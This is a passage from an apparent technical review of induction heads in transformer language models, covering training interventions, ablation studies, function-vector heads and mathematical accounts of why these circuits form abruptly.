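- natural text only
- natural text with snippets of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens
- natural text with snippets of 20 random tokens followed by the same tokens in reverse
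- natural text with an equal mix of both kinds of snippet

At the start of training, each natural text had a 50% chance of coming with a snippet, and this chance fell steadily to zero by the end. All four mixtures used the same amount of computation, so the snippets took the place of some natural text.

Training on the snippets did not consistently improve few-shot accuracy. On 14 standard benchmarks, the best mixture with snippets averaged 23.9% at 0.5 billion parameters and 24.3% at 1 billion, while natural text alone averaged 23.6% and 24.2%. These benchmarks may be too hard to distinguish such small models, since several are multiple-choice exams on which guessing scores about 25%. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or picking one from a list, all four mixtures did about equally well at the two smaller sizes, but natural text alone was clearly best at 1 billion parameters.

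Sabry and Belz say that the snippets reliably increased induction activity and conclude that strengthening a mechanism doesn't make a model depend on it. Their measurements support the claim of increased activity at the smaller sizes, where the models trained on the best mixture with snippets had slightly more active induction heads than those trained on natural text alone (five against three, and eight against seven), and the heads appeared in earlier layers. At 1 billion parameters, however, the model trained on natural text had 12 active induction heads and the comparison model with snippets had six. The model trained on natural text also did best on the simpler tasks, as one would expect if induction heads helped.

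They also removed the strongest induction heads from the finished models. Accuracy on the simpler tasks fell most in the models trained only on natural text, which they take to mean that the snippets produced more redundant heads.

The study examined the heads only at the end of training, so it provides little evidence about when they formed, and "earlier" refers to their layer. The snippets also displaced natural text, and models trained with them predicted ordinary text less well at every size. For the mixture with forward copies, the gap was about 0.17 nats per token at 0.13 billion parameters and 0.06 at 1 billion. Any benefit from better induction would have had to outweigh this disadvantage.

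Even when trained on the snippets with reversed tokens, the models barely developed heads for copying backwards. The highest score for backward copying was about 0.04, while forward induction heads in the smaller models scored close to 1. Evidently, how often a pattern appears in the data isn't the only thing that determines which heads form.

### Agreement on the score, disagreement on few-shot learning

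| Experiment | Effect on induction heads | In-context learning score | Few-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smeared keys | Form in one-layer models, and sooner in deeper ones | Rises in one-layer models, and sooner in deeper ones | Not measured |
| Repeating or removing influential samples | Form sooner or later | Moves in the same direction | Not measured |
| HAPAX | Fewer, weaker and more gradual | Near zero, then negative | Similar average on abstractive tasks, much lower on most copying tasks |
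| Added snippets | Slightly more at the two smaller sizes, fewer at 1 billion parameters | Not measured | No consistent gain |

The three experiments that measured the in-context learning score all found that it changed along with induction. They intervened on different things (the architecture, the data and the loss), so it would be hard to find one confounder that explains all three results. When in-context learning is measured by this score, Olsson and colleagues' causal claim looks right, at least in models with up to a few billion parameters.

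*Mechanistic Data Attribution* describes induction heads as a foundational mechanism for in-context learning, while Şahin and colleagues find their link to abstractive tasks weaker than researchers had supposed. Most of the apparent conflict comes from two meanings of in-context learning, because *Mechanistic Data Attribution* reports only the loss-based measure and not few-shot learning. Olsson and colleagues expected the two to go together on average, but HAPAX shows that training can make them diverge widely. Sabry and Belz add that slightly more induction activity doesn't necessarily improve few-shot accuracy, although their results at 1 billion parameters are also compatible with a link.

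Researchers still disagree about the looser matching that induction heads may perform. HAPAX left one strong prefix-matching head, along with several that attend to the right token without promoting it. The translation head described by Olsson and colleagues similarly has a high prefix-matching score and a low copying score. Such heads could still help HAPAX models with abstractive tasks by passing what they find to later layers. HAPAX separates those tasks from the sudden jump and from most literal copying, but showing that they don't need induction heads at all would require a model that learns them without any prefix matching.

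## Which in-context abilities are lost when induction heads are removed

Ablation tests how much a normally trained model relies on induction heads by removing them and measuring what the model can no longer do. Changing how a model trains shows only what it can learn without them. Most ablation results indicate that induction heads matter for literal copying and for the in-context learning score. Results for few-shot accuracy conflict, partly because heads that score highly for induction often also do other things.

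### How to remove a head

An attention head adds a vector to the residual stream at each position. Zero ablation sets that vector to zero, which is simple but can do more damage than intended. Suppose a head always adds between 4 and 6 units in some direction, depending on the text. Zeroing it removes about 5 units that don't depend on the text, and the later layers may fail only because they were never trained on such inputs. Mean ablation replaces the output with the head's average over many texts (5 units in this example), so the model loses only the part that varies.

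A head's output can also change where later heads attend. Olsson and colleagues excluded this effect by zeroing heads while holding later heads' attention weights at their values in the intact model. This method would greatly understate the importance of a previous-token head, because its main effect is on where the induction head attends.

Removing almost any part of a network hurts its performance somewhat, so a drop after removing induction heads means little without a comparison. The usual control is to remove the same number of randomly chosen heads, ideally from the same layers, since some layers matter more than others.

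Ablation can also make a head look less important than it is. If two heads promote the same token, the model may do just as well with either one missing, and a researcher who removes them one at a time could conclude that neither matters. Later layers may also make up for a removed head. Removing many heads together reduces this problem, but a larger group is more likely to include heads that matter for unrelated reasons.

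### Small models

Olsson and colleagues carried out more than 50,000 ablations on their small models, removing one head at a time at successive checkpoints and measuring the loss each time. In the models without MLPs, induction heads appeared to account for almost all in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training. The researchers call the ablations by far their strongest evidence for the models tested.

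"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes the evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in small models with MLPs as strong, but the evidence that these heads are the main source as only suggestive. The paper includes no ablations for its six larger models. The number of heads grows roughly as the cube root of a model's parameter count, and the computation needed to test each head grows in proportion to the parameter count, so a full set of ablations on a model 1,000 times larger takes about 10,000 times as much computation.

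For most heads other than induction heads, removing the head raised the in-context learning score. This happened because the score is the difference between two losses, so it can rise even when the model gets worse. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, and removing a head that helps with ordinary prediction raises these to 3.4 and 2.8. The model is now worse at both positions, but its score has gone up from 0.4 to 0.6. The loss rises less at the 500th token because the model can recover some of the lost predictions by copying from earlier in the passage. A change in the score after an ablation therefore needs to be checked against both losses.

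Later work on small models with MLPs supports the cautious reading. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, zeroed the strongest induction head in each of eight small public models and tested them on a synthetic copying task. In OPT-125M, Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M, removing this head had a larger effect than removing any of 24 random heads. In the GPT-2 models, the effect was weak or indistinguishable from chance. This may be because several heads in GPT-2 can do the same job, in which case removing only the strongest is a poor test.

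Removing the MLP from the same layer affected copying about as much as removing the head, or more. In Pythia 70M, removing the MLP changed the copying score by 2.16, and removing the head changed it by 1.41. An MLP is much bigger than one head and processes every token, so removing it probably harms many abilities at once, and its effect on copying doesn't show that it is a copying mechanism.

Removing the induction head seems to be more selective. Saldaña Ulloa also measured how much better Pythia 160M predicts real words than impossible strings of letters, and removing the head barely changed the gap (from 4.32 to 4.36 bits per byte). Still, the MLP result shows that a head can be necessary for copying without being sufficient.

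### Ten heads out of a thousand

None of these experiments measured few-shot accuracy. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, measured it in two much larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked each model's heads by prefix-matching score and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with averages, which is about 10 or 31 of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads. As a control, they removed equal numbers of random heads from the same layers.

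Their main tasks use the meaningless labels "Foo" and "Bar", so the model has to work out from the prompt what the labels stand for. In three of the tasks, "Foo" marks strings of letters with a certain structure, such as X H X H for repetition, V D D D for recursion and X B V B X for centre-embedding, while "Bar" marks random letters. In another, one label goes with a fruit and an animal ("grape shark") and the other with a piece of furniture and a profession ("couch soldier"). With ten examples in the prompt, Llama-3-8B had the following accuracy, where guessing would score 50%:

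| Task | Intact model | Top 1% of induction heads removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% of induction heads removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Recursion | 91.5% | 67.9% | 86.5% | 52.9% | 84.6% |
| Centre-embedding | 80.4% | 53.0% | 74.6% | 50.7% | 71.5% |
| Word pairs | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |

The drops on the letter tasks are large, but these tasks suit induction heads unusually well. X H X H is itself an instance of [A][B] … [A] → [B], so the heads may help the model detect the repetition, whether or not they also help it learn what "Foo" means.

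The word pairs are a better test because Crosbie and Shutova made sure that a prompt asking about "mango shark" never included an example like "mango monkey", so the model couldn't find the label by matching an identical word. Removing 1% of the heads lowered the score by only 3 points with ten examples, but by 11 with five. Removing 3% lowered it by 30 points, compared with about 1 for random heads, so general damage is unlikely to explain the drop.

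On standard language tasks, ablation left the models doing little better with examples in the prompt than without any.

To check that these heads work by induction, Crosbie and Shutova also tried a more targeted intervention, attention knockout. They left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed something similar to the current token. With 3% of heads treated this way, accuracy on the word pairs fell to 82.2%, so much of the heads' contribution depends on the induction pattern. But for every task in the table, knocking out the pattern in 3% of heads did less harm than removing the heads, which suggests that the heads probably do something else too.

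### Function-vector heads

In-context learning may also depend on function-vector heads, the attention heads that carry a compact internal representation of a task. Todd and colleagues (2024) and Hendel and colleagues (2023) found that a language model forms this representation, called a function vector, from the examples in a prompt. Adding the vector to the model's computation can make the model perform the task without any useful examples in the prompt.

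To find them, researchers use prompts whose examples have the wrong answers. If a prompt pairs Greece with Beijing, China with Cairo and Egypt with Athens, then asks about Japan, the model has little reason to answer "Tokyo". The researchers then replace one head's output with its average over prompts that pair countries with their real capitals. The function-vector score is the resulting change:

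function-vector score = *P*(right answer, head's output replaced) − *P*(right answer, head's output unchanged)

A high score means that this one head supplies information about the task that the scrambled examples don't.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters (seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2). In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by function-vector score and the top 2% by induction score had no heads in common, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15%. The two scores are still related, since in most models a typical function-vector head ranks around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

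Simple ablations are misleading because the sets of induction heads and function-vector heads they remove can overlap. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads, as Crosbie and Shutova had found. Removing function-vector heads instead lowered accuracy even more. As more heads were removed, the effects of the two ablations became more similar, but so did the sets of heads being removed.

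They therefore repeated the experiment, this time sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and the top 2% of induction heads when removing function-vector heads. They tested 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt, and removed between 1% and 20% of all heads.

In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads hurt it substantially. The gap between induction heads and function-vector heads widened with model size. In the smallest model, the two mattered about equally.

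The in-context learning score, by contrast, depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads in models with at least 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either kind had no more effect on the score than removing random heads. This appears to conflict with the ablations by Olsson and colleagues, who found a clear effect in small models with MLPs. The two studies used different models and different methods for choosing and removing heads, so it is hard to say which difference matters.

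### How fair is the comparison?

The induction score measures whether a head attends to the right place in a sequence of random tokens, whether or not this helps with any real task, while the function-vector score measures how much a head improves the model's answers on few-shot tasks. Because researchers select function-vector heads for their effect on few-shot accuracy, it is less surprising that removing them harms it. Yin and Steinhardt used separate tasks to find the heads and to test them, so the result isn't circular, but the comparison still favors function-vector heads.

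The exclusion rule has a similar weakness. An induction head that contributed a lot to few-shot tasks could get a high function-vector score for that reason, and the rule would then exclude it from the ablation. The ablated heads would be the induction heads that matter least for few-shot learning. The rule can't explain all the results, since function-vector heads with low induction scores also turned out to be important. The safest conclusion is that a head's ability to match prefixes on random text is a poor guide to its importance for few-shot tasks, at least in models above a billion parameters.

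Yin and Steinhardt think earlier studies credited induction heads with effects that came from heads that act as both induction and function-vector heads. This could explain much of what Crosbie and Shutova found, as they didn't control for function-vector scores. The choice of tasks may also matter. A model can get an arbitrary label such as "Foo" only from the prompt, but it can produce the German for "dog" from what it learned in training. Training with HAPAX, which suppresses induction, also harmed classification far more than translation. An average over 19 tasks could hide a few that depend heavily on copying.

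### Why the loss-based score favours induction heads

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* helps explain why the two measures disagree. It applies Yin and Steinhardt's method to an ordinary model, a model grown in depth during training, and a model that loops through its layers. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads reduced the in-context learning score more.

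The researchers also removed 9% of the heads and measured how much the loss rose at each position in the text. When they removed function-vector heads, the increase appeared early in the text and then stayed roughly constant, whereas when they removed induction heads, it kept growing with position, which makes sense because a longer text has more to copy.

The in-context learning score compares loss at the 50th and 500th tokens, so damage that is equal at both cancels out. The score therefore singles out induction heads partly because they help more when there is more earlier text, and it is a poor measure of the overall value of heads that help from early on. In the ordinary model, removing function-vector heads raised the loss more than removing induction heads did, even late in the text.

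The transformers in the study also differed in how much they relied on induction heads. When the researchers removed larger fractions of the heads, losing induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one on both measures. The grown model gains depth by duplicating layers, which also duplicates heads. Ten of its 12 strongest induction heads descended from two heads that were already strong before the first duplication. Each model was trained only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

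### Copying tokens and copying words

Some of the confusion over induction heads comes from treating all copying as one process. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish heads that copy the next token from heads that copy a whole word or name, which they call concept induction heads. Concept induction heads fall outside the usual definition of an induction head because they don't mainly attend to the next token.

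A tokenizer may, for instance, split the word "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". When a model is about to repeat the word, a token induction head attends to "w". A concept induction head tends to attend to the end of the word, where models usually store its meaning.

To identify concept heads, Feucht and colleagues took a head's output from just before the repeated word and inserted it into a prompt with no earlier copy of the word. They checked whether the word's second token, "ax", became more probable. A head that makes "ax" more probable before the model has reached the first token, "w", seems to carry information about more than the next token. When they used random tokens instead of real words, the largest effects were at most a third as big, which suggests that these heads copy meaningful units and not just several tokens at a time.

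The researchers studied four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each prompt had a list of ten items followed by a parallel list that the model had to continue. Depending on the task, the second list held translations, synonyms, antonyms, capitalised versions or exact copies of the items in the first.

In Llama-2-7b, removing concept heads lowered accuracy on translations, synonyms and antonyms but not on exact copying. Removing token induction heads left the model able to translate but unable to copy nonsense sequences. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, but removing token heads from Pythia-6.9b gave less clear results.

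A result like this is much more informative than a single drop in accuracy, because each removal damages abilities that the other leaves intact. If the removals only caused general damage, performance on the harder tasks should fall both times.

The model could still copy lists of English words with either kind of head removed, because it could use the other kind. Such compensation can mislead ablation studies, since someone who tested only English copying might conclude that neither kind of head matters for it.

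When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token induction heads and asked the models to repeat whole passages, the models often paraphrased them. Llama-2-7b kept the meaning of a sentence but changed its wording and word order, and Llama-3-8b rewrote a short Python loop as more compact code that does the same thing.

Olsson and colleagues suggested that the same heads handle both literal copying and looser matching. Feucht and colleagues found that mostly different heads handle each, though a few seem to do both. Researchers usually identify induction heads by scoring them on random tokens, so an ablation based on that score probably leaves in place most concept heads, which do the looser matching. This may be one reason models can still translate after losing the induction heads found this way.

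### Do induction heads turn into function-vector heads?

These ablations show that induction heads account for much of the sudden gain in the in-context learning score and for the ability to copy arbitrary sequences. They don't by themselves explain how a model works out a task from a few examples and applies it to a new case, which is the ability in-context learning is best known for.

Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints of each Pythia model and found that induction heads appear at about step 1,000 of 143,000, after roughly 2 billion tokens. Function-vector heads, which few-shot accuracy depends on most, appear at about step 16,000, after roughly 34 billion tokens, and strengthen gradually until the end of training rather than in a sudden jump.

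Few-shot accuracy starts to improve around the time induction heads form, long before function-vector heads become strong. Yin and Steinhardt followed individual heads through training and found that many of the final function-vector heads had started out with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. None of the final induction heads had earlier been strong function-vector heads.

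Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction heads are a step in the development of function-vector heads, which represent the whole task. A model would first learn to find and copy a matching token, and some of the heads that do this would later become function-vector heads. Removing induction heads from a finished model would then not reveal their most important contribution, which they made earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt also note that some function-vector heads have low induction scores throughout training, which is difficult to reconcile with the conjecture.

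Another possible explanation is that a head that seems to change roles performs both, and its induction score falls only because its attention is spread over more kinds of pattern. If few-shot learning depended on heads that perform both roles, function-vector heads that do little induction should matter less. But removing those heads still causes substantial harm.

Evidence from other models is mixed. In OLMo-2-7b, Feucht and colleagues found that some of the strongest concept heads had begun as token-copying heads, but the pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9b. In the grown 3-billion-parameter model, two early heads gave rise to six of the 12 strongest function-vector heads, while a different pair produced most of the strongest induction heads. The first pair could still have done some induction early on.

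Even if many heads change roles, the first role may not be necessary for the second. A head that already finds relevant earlier text may be a convenient starting point, and training might have used a different one if it weren't available. Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop. HAPAX comes close to that experiment, and its models learned abstractive tasks at about the usual time. However, a few prefix-matching heads survived, and they might have been enough to start the process.

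## Why induction heads form abruptly

Gradient descent changes a model's weights in many small steps, so it isn't obvious why induction heads should form suddenly. Nothing in the training text seems to trigger the change, because the samples that *Mechanistic Data Attribution* identified as most influential are spread evenly throughout training. The best explanation so far is that an induction head has several parts, and each does little to reduce the loss until the others work.

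### A toy model with up to three parts

As an illustration, suppose that a circuit's ability is the product of the strengths of its parts. A part with strength 0 is missing, and a part with strength 1 works perfectly. For three parts with strengths *a*, *b* and *c*,

loss = (1 − *abc*)² / 2

Gradient flow is an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Under gradient flow, *a* changes at the rate

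d*a*/d*t* = *bc*(1 − *abc*)

and the equations for *b* and *c* have the same form. The factor *bc* causes the delay. If *b* and *c* are both 0.01, *a* grows about 10,000 times more slowly than it would if the other two parts worked perfectly.

Now let all the parts start at 0.01, so that they stay equal as they grow. With two parts, the ability *p* follows a logistic curve, d*p*/d*t* = 2*p*(1 − *p*), and the time it takes to rise from *p*₀ to *p* is

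*t* = ½ ln[*p*(1 − *p*₀) / (*p*₀(1 − *p*))]

With three parts, each strength *s* grows at the rate *s*²(1 − *s*³). While *s* is small, this gives *s* ≈ 1/(100 − *t*), which stays low for a long time and then rises sharply.

| Number of parts | Time to reach 10% ability | Further time to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 98 | 2.0 |

The rise from 10% to 90% takes about two time units in every case, but the delay before the rise becomes far longer. With three parts, the rise takes up only 2% of the run, so it looks like a jump on a graph of the whole run.

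A lower starting ability explains only a little of this. Two parts with strengths of 0.001 each start with the same ability as three parts with strengths of 0.01 each, since both products are one millionth, and the two parts reach 10% ability in 5.8 time units.

The parts grow throughout the wait. After 90 time units, each of the three strengths has risen from 0.01 to about 0.1, while the ability is still only 0.1%. Measuring the parts would reveal progress long before a test of the ability showed any, as it did for Nanda and colleagues with modular addition.

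Exact-match scoring of arithmetic also involves a product, but that product is in the metric, so scoring each digit separately removes the jump. The toy model's product is in the network, where it determines what the network can do and how fast each part improves, so no change of metric would make the ability itself rise earlier.

### Holding parts of the circuit fixed

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) used a similar toy model, with three vectors instead of three numbers, and then tested the idea on small two-layer transformers without MLPs. Each input showed two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then repeated one of the images, and the model had to give its label. The labels changed at random between inputs, so memorising them did not help.

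Accuracy first settled at about 50%, above the 20% expected from guessing among the five possible labels, because the model had learned to choose between the two labels in its context. Accuracy then rose suddenly to 99.99%, just as heads in the second layer began attending to the right label.

To find out which parts were holding each other up, the researchers used a method they call clamping. They replaced some of the network's activations with ideal values throughout training, which left the network to learn only the rest. In the toy model, clamping one of three parts at full strength cuts the wait from 98 time units to 3.5, and clamping two almost eliminates it. The network, which in these experiments used a single second-layer head, behaved in much the same way:

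| What the researchers supplied from the start | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token step | A sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 steps |
| The copying step | A short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| The previous-token and copying steps | Close to a smooth exponential curve |
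| Everything except copying | A smooth exponential curve |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the jump comes mainly from three interacting parts: passing the previous token forward, matching it with the current token, and copying the answer to the output. The importance of copying was surprising because most earlier work had treated it as easy.

Experiments that varied the data supported this division. When Singh and colleagues used more characters, matching took longer to learn but copying didn't, and when they used more labels, copying took longer but matching didn't. Either change delayed the jump, as one would expect if it happens only once the slowest part of the circuit has been learned. They suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder, but they didn't test this.

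When the researchers supplied the whole previous-token step, they also kept its output separate from the other information in the residual stream, so some of the speed-up could come from that separation.

The smeared-key experiment by Olsson and colleagues is the closest equivalent in language models, since it also gave the network easy access to the previous token. In models with two or more layers, the phase change still occurred, but sooner. The product model would predict both results, since two parts still have to develop together.

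The small transformers also trained faster when they had more heads than the task required. A network with only one second-layer head active throughout training still learned the task, but the jump came later. In the full network, the head that had learned fastest when it was the only one active was the first to become an induction head and ended up the strongest.

### Simpler solutions come first

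Unlike the toy model, real networks already do something useful before the abrupt change. The 50% plateau in Singh and colleagues' experiment is one example, and other small tasks show the same pattern.

Reddy (2024), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, reproduced abrupt learning in a minimal attention-only network. The network saw a list of items with their labels, then had to label another item. It could memorise each item's label or find the answer in the list. The strategy it learned depended on features that the data shared with natural language, such as many items, very uneven item frequencies, and repeats of the same item that cluster together. Reddy also built a simplified model of an induction head with three adjustable numbers. As Singh and colleagues point out, Reddy tracked measures of progress that rise along with the ability, and these give weaker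 evidence about causes than clamping does.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) identified the intermediate solutions precisely in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences drawn from a vocabulary of two or three tokens, in which the probability of each token depended only on the one before. These probabilities changed from sequence to sequence, so the model had to estimate them from the context.

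For example, suppose that B follows A 90% of the time and A follows B 60% of the time. Over a long sequence, 60% of the tokens are B. A model could use this sequence in three ways:

| Method | Probability of B after A | Probability of B after B |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both tokens as equally likely | 50% | 50% |
| Count single tokens | 60% | 60% |
| Count pairs of tokens | 90% | 40% |

The transformers went through all three methods in this order. The loss fell quickly to the level achievable by counting single tokens, barely improved for a long time, then fell quickly again as an induction head formed. An induction head can count pairs because it attends to every token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. On sequences in which each token depends on the previous two, larger transformers went through four stages, with a plateau before each new kind of count.

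Learning to count single tokens seems to delay learning to count pairs. When Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on sequences in which single-token counts carried no information, the models learned pair statistics much faster, even when tested on the original kind of sequence. They say only that the simpler solution *may* delay the better one, which is sensible because the altered sequences could also have been easier to learn from for other reasons.

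Their mathematical analysis of a simplified model suggests how the delay arises. At the start of training, the second layer gets a clear signal to match tokens, but the first layer gets no useful signal about the previous token. It is mostly pushed towards the current token, which favours counting single tokens. The first layer gets a signal to look one token back only after the second layer has begun to match. As in the product model, the learning signal for one part depends on how well another part already works.

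The analysis also implied that, before the first layer learns to look back exactly one token, it should temporarily favour looking back any odd number of tokens, although only the previous token is useful. The researchers found this pattern in real transformers shortly before the second fall in the loss. Such a specific match is good evidence that the simplified model captures something about how real transformers learn.

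### From thousands of weights to three numbers

Muşat and colleagues explain mathematically why a description with so few variables can work. Their simplified two-layer transformer has 28*D*² weights, where *D* is the length of the vectors that represent items and labels, so it has about 115,000 weights when *D* is 64. They prove that 19 numbers are enough to describe how all these weights change during training on their labelling task.

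The proof relies on symmetry. Rotating the vectors for all the items in the same way leaves the task unchanged, so the average gradient can't favour any particular item. The weights can therefore grow only in the 19 patterns that treat all items alike, such as "match each item with itself". The proof assumes that all the weights start at zero, the data is perfectly symmetrical, and the gradients are averaged over every possible input. The weights also had the predicted structure in experiments with ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

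Only three of the 19 numbers became large, and they correspond to attending to the previous item, matching it with the current one, and outputting the label. When the researchers let only these three change, the induction head formed in nearly the same way, but slightly sooner. The three correspond exactly to the numbers in Reddy's model, which Reddy had chosen by hand.

Starting from zero would be fatal in the toy model, because every strength would then stay at zero forever. Muşat and colleagues' network can start from zero because softmax turns equal scores into equal attention. An untrained head therefore averages everything in the context, and the average contains a little of the right answer. With *N* item–label pairs in the context, the circuit develops in a fixed order:

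1. The output step comes first, because even an average over the whole context is better than nothing. It takes a time proportional to *N*, since a longer list dilutes the right label.
2. Matching comes next. It depends on the weak and diffuse output of the untrained first layer, which dilutes the signal a second time, so this step takes a time proportional to *N*².
3. Attention to the previous item comes last and develops quickly, since the rest of the circuit now makes it very useful.

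The total time is therefore proportional to *N*² when *N* is large, so doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples it. To prove this, Muşat and colleagues assumed that only the three numbers can change, that all input vectors are at right angles to one another, and that the question always concerns the last pair. Their experiments agreed with the formula.

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, extends the approach to a wider class of tasks, including ones that require several lookups in a row. It proves that a network that starts with the simplified structure keeps it, but shows only by experiment that networks starting elsewhere move towards it. When several circuits could solve the same task, the initial weights determined which one formed, with sharp boundaries between the starting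 points that led to each.

### Does anyone derive a true phase transition?

None of these accounts requires a phase transition as physicists define the term. In the product model, the ability follows a smooth curve that looks like a jump only because of the long wait before it rises.

Physicists distinguish several kinds of rapid change. In a first-order transition, a quantity jumps at a critical point, as density does when water boils. In a second-order transition, the quantity begins to change at a definite point but changes continuously, as when a cooling piece of iron becomes magnetic. A crossover can be rapid but has no critical point. Strictly speaking, both kinds of transition exist only in the limit of an infinitely large system.

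In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) derive a first-order transition for one part of the induction circuit. They study a single attention head that has to output the previous token at every position. They calculate which attention pattern is most probable given the training data and a prior that favours small weights, rather than following the head through training.

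Lavie and colleagues derive an effective landscape with two valleys, one for a pattern that spreads attention evenly and one for a pattern that attends to the previous token. The deeper valley corresponds to the more probable pattern. More training data deepens the previous-token valley. In their main example, it becomes the deeper of the two at about 300 training sequences, and the most probable pattern switches abruptly. Networks trained with Adam, a standard optimiser, switched at about the predicted point, and their loss fell suddenly there.

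This is a true phase transition in the amount of training data, not in training time. Each point on Lavie and colleagues' graphs is a separate network trained on a dataset of fixed size, whereas the phase change in language models happens within a single training run. Although a language model sees more text as it trains, the theory describes where training settles, and a model 1% of the way through training hasn't settled. The derivation also assumes very wide networks, long sequences and strong regularisation (a strong pull towards small weights), and it covers only the previous-token step.

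The result depends on softmax. With linear attention, which omits softmax, the theory predicts a second-order transition from ignoring the context to attending to all of it equally, then a gradual shift to attending to the previous token. Experiments also confirmed this prediction. Multiplication of parts may therefore not be the only source of abruptness, since softmax can produce a sharp threshold within a single layer.

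Lavie and colleagues argue that a first-order transition happens without warning, which would make the start of copying impossible to predict from anything observable. This follows from their theory for networks trained on ever larger datasets, but not for a single training run, because the theory doesn't describe the path the weights take. Lavie and colleagues also point out that even exact formulas for how long an induction head takes to form can't distinguish a phase transition from a crossover. The *N*² result therefore doesn't show that a transition occurs in training time.

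### Formation as a rare random event

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, proposes a more dramatic explanation, modelled on nucleation, the process by which a crystal starts to form in a cooling liquid. A small cluster of molecules usually dissolves again, and a crystal grows only when random motion happens to produce a cluster that is large enough. In the same way, Dong argues, a circuit forms when its last missing parts happen to line up in a single random attempt, and getting all but one right is worth nothing. The rate at which circuits form is

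rate = sites × attempts × drive × *e*^(−*βK*) − destruction

where *K* is the number of missing parts, *β* measures how much each one adds to the difficulty, and the drive depends on how much of the relevant data the model sees.

This account needs more support. It comes from a preprint by one independent researcher, and the physical version of the theory depends on an assumption about the randomness of training that Dong says nobody has proved for transformers. In some of the experiments, the model must predict whether the number of 1s at certain positions is odd. Knowing all but one of those digits reveals nothing about the answer, so the task rules out partial credit by design. Edelman and colleagues' transformers, by contrast, got partial credit for counting single tokens.

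Dong also reports that removing one part of a circuit from Pythia models left a median of 17% of the ability. This shows that the finished circuit needs all its parts, but it is little evidence of how the circuit formed. In the product model, setting one strength to zero also destroys the ability, even though every part grew smoothly and chance played no role.

Dong's measurements suggest that chance plays a smaller role in language models than in the artificial tasks. In one artificial task, *β* is around 1.75, which means that each missing part makes the wait nearly six times as long. Estimates for real models run from about 0.23 to 1.0, or a factor of 1.3 to 2.7 for each missing part. Dong accepts that circuit formation in real models is not a blind search, and proposes that the easier parts form first because they are useful by themselves, leaving only a small final step to chance. This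 claim is more plausible and much closer to the other accounts. But if the final step is a rare random event, its timing should still vary noticeably between otherwise similar runs, and Aoyama and colleagues found little difference between random seeds.

### A harder task with several jumps

Induction heads can solve a task only if the answer is in the context. *Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) changed Reddy's task so that copying wasn't enough. It used three labelling schemes, each with its own labels for the same 64 kinds of item. The model was given four items labelled under one scheme and had to label another item under that scheme. It therefore had to infer which scheme applied, much as a language model has to infer from a few examples that it should name capital cities.

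A two-layer transformer with one head per layer learned this in three jumps, each with its own circuit:

| Phase | Accuracy | What the circuit uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–40% | The new item only |
| 2 | About 75% | The new item and the labels in the examples, but not which item each label belongs to |
| 3 | 100% | The complete pairs of items and labels |

In the first phase, the model has memorised the three possible labels for each item and can do little more than guess among them. In the second phase, it uses the labels in the examples without their items. Minegishi and colleagues explain how this helps using a simpler version of the task, with two schemes and no repeated items or labels. Say the new item's label must be either X or Y. If X is already in the examples, it belongs to a different item, so the answer is Y. With nine items and four examples, the examples include the wrong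 one of the two labels half the time, which would raise accuracy from 50% to 75%.

The third circuit reuses part of the induction mechanism. Its first layer combines each label with the item before it, as a previous-token head does, and its second layer attends to the combined pairs. This suggests one way an early circuit could contribute to few-shot learning even when there is nothing to copy.

Attention patterns changed when accuracy jumped, which links each jump to a circuit but doesn't prove that the circuit caused it. Minegishi and colleagues connect the second phase to a puzzling finding by Min and colleagues (2022) that language models still do well on few-shot tasks when the examples have random labels. A circuit that responds only to which labels occur would be unaffected by how they are paired with the examples.

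When Minegishi and colleagues gave the transformer several heads per layer, accuracy rose more smoothly because different heads developed different circuits in parallel. The attention patterns of individual heads still changed abruptly. Few-shot accuracy in a language model could therefore rise gradually even if the circuits behind it each formed suddenly. The experiment demonstrates this only in a small network, so large models may behave differently.

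### What synthetic tasks leave out

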